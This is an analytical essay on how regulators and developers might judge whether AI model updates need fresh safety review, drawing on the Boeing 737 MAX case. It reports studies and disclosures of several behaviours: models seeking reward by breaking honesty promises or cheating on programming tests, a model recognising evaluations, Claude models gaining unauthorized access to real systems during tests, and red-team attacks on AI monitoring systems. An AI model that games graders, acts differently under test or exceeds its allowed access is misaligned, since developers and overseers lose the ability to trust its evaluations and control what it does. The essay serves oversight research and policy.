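OpenAI treated a point release very differently in February 2026, when it classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" for cybersecurity under its framework. It had not placed any earlier model in that class. OpenAI published a system card with the results of three kinds of test, in which the model solved hacking puzzles, attacked known weaknesses in web applications and moved through simulated networks. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold and was applying the extra safeguards as a precaution.

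OpenAI based this classification on what the new model might be able to do, not on how much it differed from the previous one.

Developers can also publish what happened during training, which outsiders cannot test. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.8, another point release of 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, reports Anthropic's disclosure that early snapshots of the model had speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their answers to match.

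### Versions that share a base but behave differently

The same study, by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is some of the most direct evidence that two versions of a model built from the same base can differ in what they try to do. It is about reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever it believes the grader will reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect by ordinary testing. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader:

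1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning.
2. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete the task by breaking the promise.
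4. They compared how often the two copies broke it. A large gap meant that the model's beliefs about the grader were driving its behavior.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

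The base model was the same throughout, so the extra reinforcement learning caused the difference. Later versions also sided more with the grader in 14 programming evaluations where the grader and the users wanted different styles of code, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. They changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

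OpenAI trained these versions for capability, without safety training, and did not release them, so a finished product might behave much better. The researchers also planted false beliefs to create a conflict that a model might seldom meet in practice. The experiment shows that further training on one base can change a model's priorities a great deal, but not that any particular update on the market has done so.

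It also casts doubt on checking an update by running the old tests on the new version and comparing the scores. The later o3 broke its promise 9 per cent of the time when it thought the grader wanted honesty, compared with 24 per cent for the earlier version. A developer that tested only under that condition would conclude that the model had become more honest.

Some models also recognize this kind of test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences as a trap and wrote code in the style the users preferred. The researchers chose that example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common the behavior is. But a developer may have to vary its tests between versions, because a model that has learned to recognize them can pass without improving.

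In a separate experiment, the researchers examined gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with freely available weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A version trained to cheat on programming tests shifted its behavior towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, while the unmodified model shifted by 33. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, and the EU would not treat the result as a new model unless the training was extensive or the change was otherwise significant.

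### Computation as a measure of change

Both the EU and the two states use computation to decide which models to regulate. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 make this look less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

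Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not frontier models under SB 53, so the law does not require a transparency report for them or for modified versions that stay below that threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but another developer with equally efficient methods could decide not to.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. He said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more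 efficiently. The company's argument is easier to believe because the lower threshold would cover more of its own models.

Even a well-chosen threshold is based on the total computation used to train a model, not on how much the latest version has changed. For example, a developer might train a base model, release it as version 1.0, and then train it further for two updates.

| Version | Operations added | Total operations | Frontier model under SB 53? |
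|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.1 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.2 | 1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

Version 1.2 is the first to need a report, although it involved the least new training and version 1.1 might have changed far more in behavior. If an outside company had trained both updates, it would have used 31 per cent of the original computation, just under the EU's one-third test. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make all three versions frontier models, but it would not settle how the developer should decide whether each update was substantial.

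Developers have also discussed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use it to set common limits and agree not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

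That is a serious weakness for judging updates. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues compared differed only in their reinforcement learning, so they would all have had the same pretraining loss. The measures also differ in which kinds of change they can detect.

| Change to the model | Adds to training computation? | Changes pretraining loss? | New model in the EU if the same provider makes it? |
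|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More pretraining of the same base | Yes | Yes | No |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
| New system prompt | No | No | No |
| New tools | No | No | No |

The amount of computation used to train a model is still useful for deciding which developers to regulate, because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it cannot replace comparing how the old and new versions behave with the instructions and tools that users will have.

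## How far the aircraft case applies to AI updates

The FAA's rules for changed aircraft are an obvious precedent for AI updates, because in both cases someone has to decide how much of an existing product to review again. But researchers who have written about the MAX and AI together have mostly compared the organizations involved and paid less attention to how those organizations handle changes.

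### Published comparisons

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest comparison. It borrows an idea from research on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, that people in an organization who repeatedly depart from a safety norm without anything going wrong come to regard the departure as normal. Four conditions encourage this: pressure to meet schedules, treating past success as proof of safety, a division of labor that keeps warnings from decision-makers, and regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee. The researchers see all four in AI development.

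Barkett and colleagues' most direct comparison is about self-certification. They liken AI developers, who write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results, to the Boeing staff who made findings for the FAA. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had in one respect, because Boeing's representatives applied rules that the FAA had written, and the FAA could take back the work it had delegated.

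The idea of gradual drift fits only part of the MAX evidence. Boeing used the 737's service record to argue against better alerts, and the FAA treated the safe landing of Flight 043 as a sign that crews could cope. But MCAS was new, so nobody had grown used to its failures. The FAA missed the danger mainly because key engineers did not know how the system had changed.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting in this way, because the full evidence appears only after a disaster. They also accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than Boeing was. They suggest checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest slipping standards. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's switch from numerical triggers to judgement would be a good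 case to examine.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, treats the MAX as a warning against relying too heavily on a manufacturer's own staff. It says Boeing self-certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. The inspector general's figures count certification plans instead of parts, so the two are hard to compare. The proposal also draws the more modest lesson that even aviation's strong safety system leaves some risk, so people should be realistic about what AI audits can achieve.

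The MAX's history suggests four lessons for AI updates:

1. Developers will bargain over a label that brings extra costs.
2. Reviewers must judge a small change by its effect on the whole system, including the users.
3. Safety evidence from an earlier version holds only while its assumptions hold.
4. An assessor who works for the developer needs a protected way to reach an outside authority.

These are extrapolations from the aircraft case. Barkett and colleagues make recommendations related to the last two, but they discuss only new generations of models, not smaller updates.

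### Where aircraft and AI models differ

The FAA could concentrate on what was new in the MAX because it had examined the rest of the 737 before, however long ago. For most AI models, no regulator checked the first version against a full list of rules, so reviewing only the changes means assuming that everything else is safe. This is a reason to examine some updates more fully than aviation practice would suggest, at least until someone has done a thorough first review.

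AI also lacks agreed hazard classes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that AI companies do not make standardized risk claims that outsiders can verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. According to a blog commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Another company could use "low" to mean something else. Boeing put MCAS in the wrong hazard class even though aviation had an agreed scale, but the scale let investigators show what that mistake had allowed.

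Two other differences favor AI developers. They can rerun automated tests on every version at little cost, while Boeing needed pilots and simulators. They can also withdraw an update quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to do so, but an airline could not convert a MAX back into an NG that quickly. These differences justify lighter checks before release for many updates, if any harm would be visible and easy to undo.

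A developer can't withdraw an update because of a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. One took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Even after noticing a problem, a developer can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

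The FAA makes its main decision before an aircraft carries passengers. AI developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a check at release may come after months of use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers unreleased models, treats catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. A rule that applies only at an update's release would take effect too late for those risks.

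### Bargaining over the label

The first lesson rests on three premises:

1. A developer faces extra work or delay if it calls an update substantial.
2. The developer makes the first judgement and knows more about the update than anyone else.
3. The definition is vague enough to allow more than one honest answer.

If all three are true, the developer will tend to settle on the cheaper answer, even without intending to deceive. Boeing's conduct fits this, although the main disputes were not about whether the MAX was a significant change. Boeing accepted current rules for most of what it had changed and concentrated on avoiding the expensive consequences. It sought the alerting exception, kept pilot training at Level B and described MCAS as part of speed trim. A regulator that looks only at the classification can therefore miss most of the bargaining.

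Some evidence suggests that AI companies face the same incentive. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right. A company can reasonably keep its ambitions separate from promises it can be fined for breaking, but its binding commitments are still weaker as a result.

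A good objection to the first premise is that commercial pressure does not always push developers to play down a change. Boeing wanted airlines to think the MAX was almost the same as the NG, while AI developers usually want customers to think a new version is much better. They also sometimes choose the more demanding label, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-5.3-Codex in its "High" class for cybersecurity without definitive proof that it belonged there. But a developer can advertise a large improvement in usefulness and still report a small change in risk. Regulators could compare the two accounts and ask the developer to explain any mismatch.

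### Whether strict triggers would backfire

A precise trigger for reassessment leaves less room for bargaining but gives developers a reason to split a large change into smaller updates. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10 points or more. A developer could raise the score by 40 points through five updates of 8 points each without a new assessment.

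The FAA deals with this by adding up earlier changes of the same kind. If the AI rule counted from the last fully assessed version, the second update would reach 16 points and require an assessment, and so would the fourth. The developer would then gain little by splitting the work. The total would still leave out changes that the hacking test does not measure, so reviewers would also need the power to require an assessment on other grounds.

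Strict triggers for a full assessment could also delay safety fixes. Within days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI began undoing it. If a rule had required a full assessment first, users would have had the faulty version for longer. The objection that strict certification rules deter improvements to aircraft is stronger for AI models, because a fix may be ready in hours.

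An exemption for urgent repairs would solve this, but it would also give developers a reason to label other updates "safety fixes." OpenAI intended even the faulty update as an improvement. The exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only changes that restore an assessed version or remove a tool or permission. For a repair that needs new training, the regulator could allow immediate release and set a deadline for the assessment. The FAA's interim directive after the Lion Air crash shows the danger of this arrangement, because a second aircraft crashed before the permanent fix was ready.

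### Reviewing the whole system

The harm an AI model can do depends on the model, its tools, its safeguards and the people using it. A change to one of these can remove a protection that the others relied on. A reviewer who examines only the changed part may find that it works as intended and still miss the danger.

A hypothetical AI office assistant reads invoices and prepares payments. In the first version, a user has to approve every payment. The developer then releases an update that lets the assistant pay small invoices without confirmation. The update uses the same base model with no further training.

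| Part of the system | Change-only review | Whole-system review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accepts the old test results because the model is unchanged | Tests the model again with the power to pay |
| Payment function | Checks that it pays the right account and respects the limit | Also checks what it does when an invoice is false |
| Users | Does not examine them | Measures how many errors they used to catch and whether they notice a wrong payment afterwards |
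| Other safeguards | Assumes they still work | Checks whether any of them relied on a person approving the payment |
| Repeated errors | Considers one payment at a time | Considers many payments in a row, or one false invoice sent to many users |

The most important figure missing from the change-only review is how many mistakes users caught. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 small invoices a month and prepares a wrong payment for one in every thousand, or 100 a month.

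| Share of errors users caught | Wrong payments a month before the update | After the update | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 100 | 20 times |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | About 1.1 times |

The assistant makes the same number of mistakes before and after the update. If users were reading each payment carefully, the update makes the system 20 times worse, but if they were approving almost everything out of habit, it hardly matters. Boeing made an untested assumption about pilots when it rated MCAS, and a developer that relies on users' approval without measuring how carefully they check would be making an untested assumption about users.

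Defenders of change-only review could reply that a good review would include the users. The FAA's rule covers areas affected by a change, and removing the approval step obviously affects the people who used to approve payments. That is a fair point about this deliberately simple example, but an old component that the change now depends on is harder to catch. The assistant reads invoices the same way it did before the update, but a misreading can now send money without anyone's approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed examining "areas affecting a change" to catch such cases.

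A more serious problem is deciding where the system ends. An aircraft's parts are listed, but customers connect models to software that the developer has never seen, and nobody can test every combination. The panel's advice to match the amount of analysis to the effect of the change helps here. A developer can start with what the update newly lets the model do, then look at whatever used to prevent or correct the mistakes that this could cause.

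Outside researchers have already tested some safeguards around models in this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists two such exercises in its *Updates*. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in the other, METR and Redwood Research employees did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both. Testing the models alone would probably not have revealed them, so the wider review can be worth doing even when it covers only part of the system.

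### Evidence inherited from an earlier version

Developers often use what they know about earlier models to argue that a new one is safe. Anthropic's August report makes four claims to support its view that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The first is about its experience with earlier models, and the others are about its training methods and its tests of the models themselves.

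Experience with an old version supports a claim about a new one only if the two are similar in the ways that matter. An update can remove that similarity even if the new version passes every existing test. A developer should write down what the old evidence assumes and recheck each assumption. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, listing as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

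One precaution is to limit a claim to certain models. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued in the February 2026 edition of its report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". A stronger model therefore needed a new argument. But the limit would not require one for a model that was no more capable but had different priorities, like the later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied. The limit also did not strengthen the original evidence, and METR did not think the report adequately supported even the limited claim.

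The assumptions can also fail without any update. In the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment, the company's testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter. ai.rud.is links the gap to a retroactive change in the company's rating of chemical and biological risk. Anyone who relied on either protection when judging a new version would also have wrongly assumed it was in place.

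The best objection to applying the aircraft case here is that tests are cheap to repeat, so a developer might run all of them again instead of relying on old results. For automated tests, this objection is largely right, since Boeing reused old evidence partly because new evidence was expensive. But repeating a test also repeats its faults, such as a wrongly connected simulation. And if every recent model passes a test, its results cannot show which model is more dangerous. ai.rud.is reports that this is now true of Anthropic's best tests for automated research. Trials with human experts also remain slow and costly, so developers will still want to carry some results over.

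Developers should still use evidence from earlier versions. Several years of use without serious harm is some evidence that the next version will be safe, as a long service record was for unchanged parts of the 737. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past success as precedent rather than proof, and requiring new safety evidence for each more capable generation. For a minor update, a short explanation of why the old evidence still applies may be enough.

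### A protected channel for the developer's own assessors

The case for a protected channel is that the people best able to find a fault in a new model usually work for its developer, which controls their pay and deadlines. If colleagues dismiss a concern, it may go no further, as happened with the Boeing representative's questions about MCAS.

But people use a direct line to a regulator only if they still think there is a problem, and the representative seems to have accepted the answers. The remedy Barkett and colleagues suggest covers this case better. It would require a company to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and pass them up through someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. The mistaken claim that MCAS would shut down after a wrong sensor reading would have been more likely to reach someone who knew it was false if it had been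 made in a formal written answer.

The channel also needs a recipient able to assess the reports and act on them. FAA managers never finished reviewing their own engineers' report on MCAS after the first crash. An AI regulator with few technical staff, or no power to hold back an update, might do no better. False alarms are also a risk, since unusual behavior in AI models is common and hard to interpret. Barkett and colleagues also recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in aviation, which would at least let a regulator see whether several companies were having the same problem.

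A case at Anthropic is good evidence that an outside reviewer's request for documents can expose mistakes that an internal review has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorized access and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer, its staff found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

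### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and they differ in how much the reviewers could see. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

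Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

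The review can therefore establish whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from the evidence in its report, but not whether the report left something out. FAA engineers were in a similar position when they read Boeing's outdated safety assessment of MCAS. If METR agrees that the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, each more capable version weakens the case for low risk.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, from 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

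METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The same day, METR published a separate assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing material in general terms, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

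Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that embedding METR would not work because METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed the social ties, and its willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Boeing could complain about FAA officials but could not end their right to inspect its work, and the FAA could refuse to approve the aircraft.

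### The auditor commitments of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines that its AI task force had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in the Jerusalem Post). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

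These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't establish what the auditor may examine or publish. The accord behind them is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five published commitments covers when an update would need a new audit, so an auditor could approve one version and never examine the next.

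The companies will also choose their own auditors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes bills and laws that would give governments a larger role. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would make the largest developers use licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program in which a state department may approve up to five auditing organizations. Licensing would not end the conflict of interest, but it would let someone other than the developer remove an auditor who was too lenient.

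An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Boeing's representatives had the FAA's rules, though some were old. The six AI companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and those standards will be internal.
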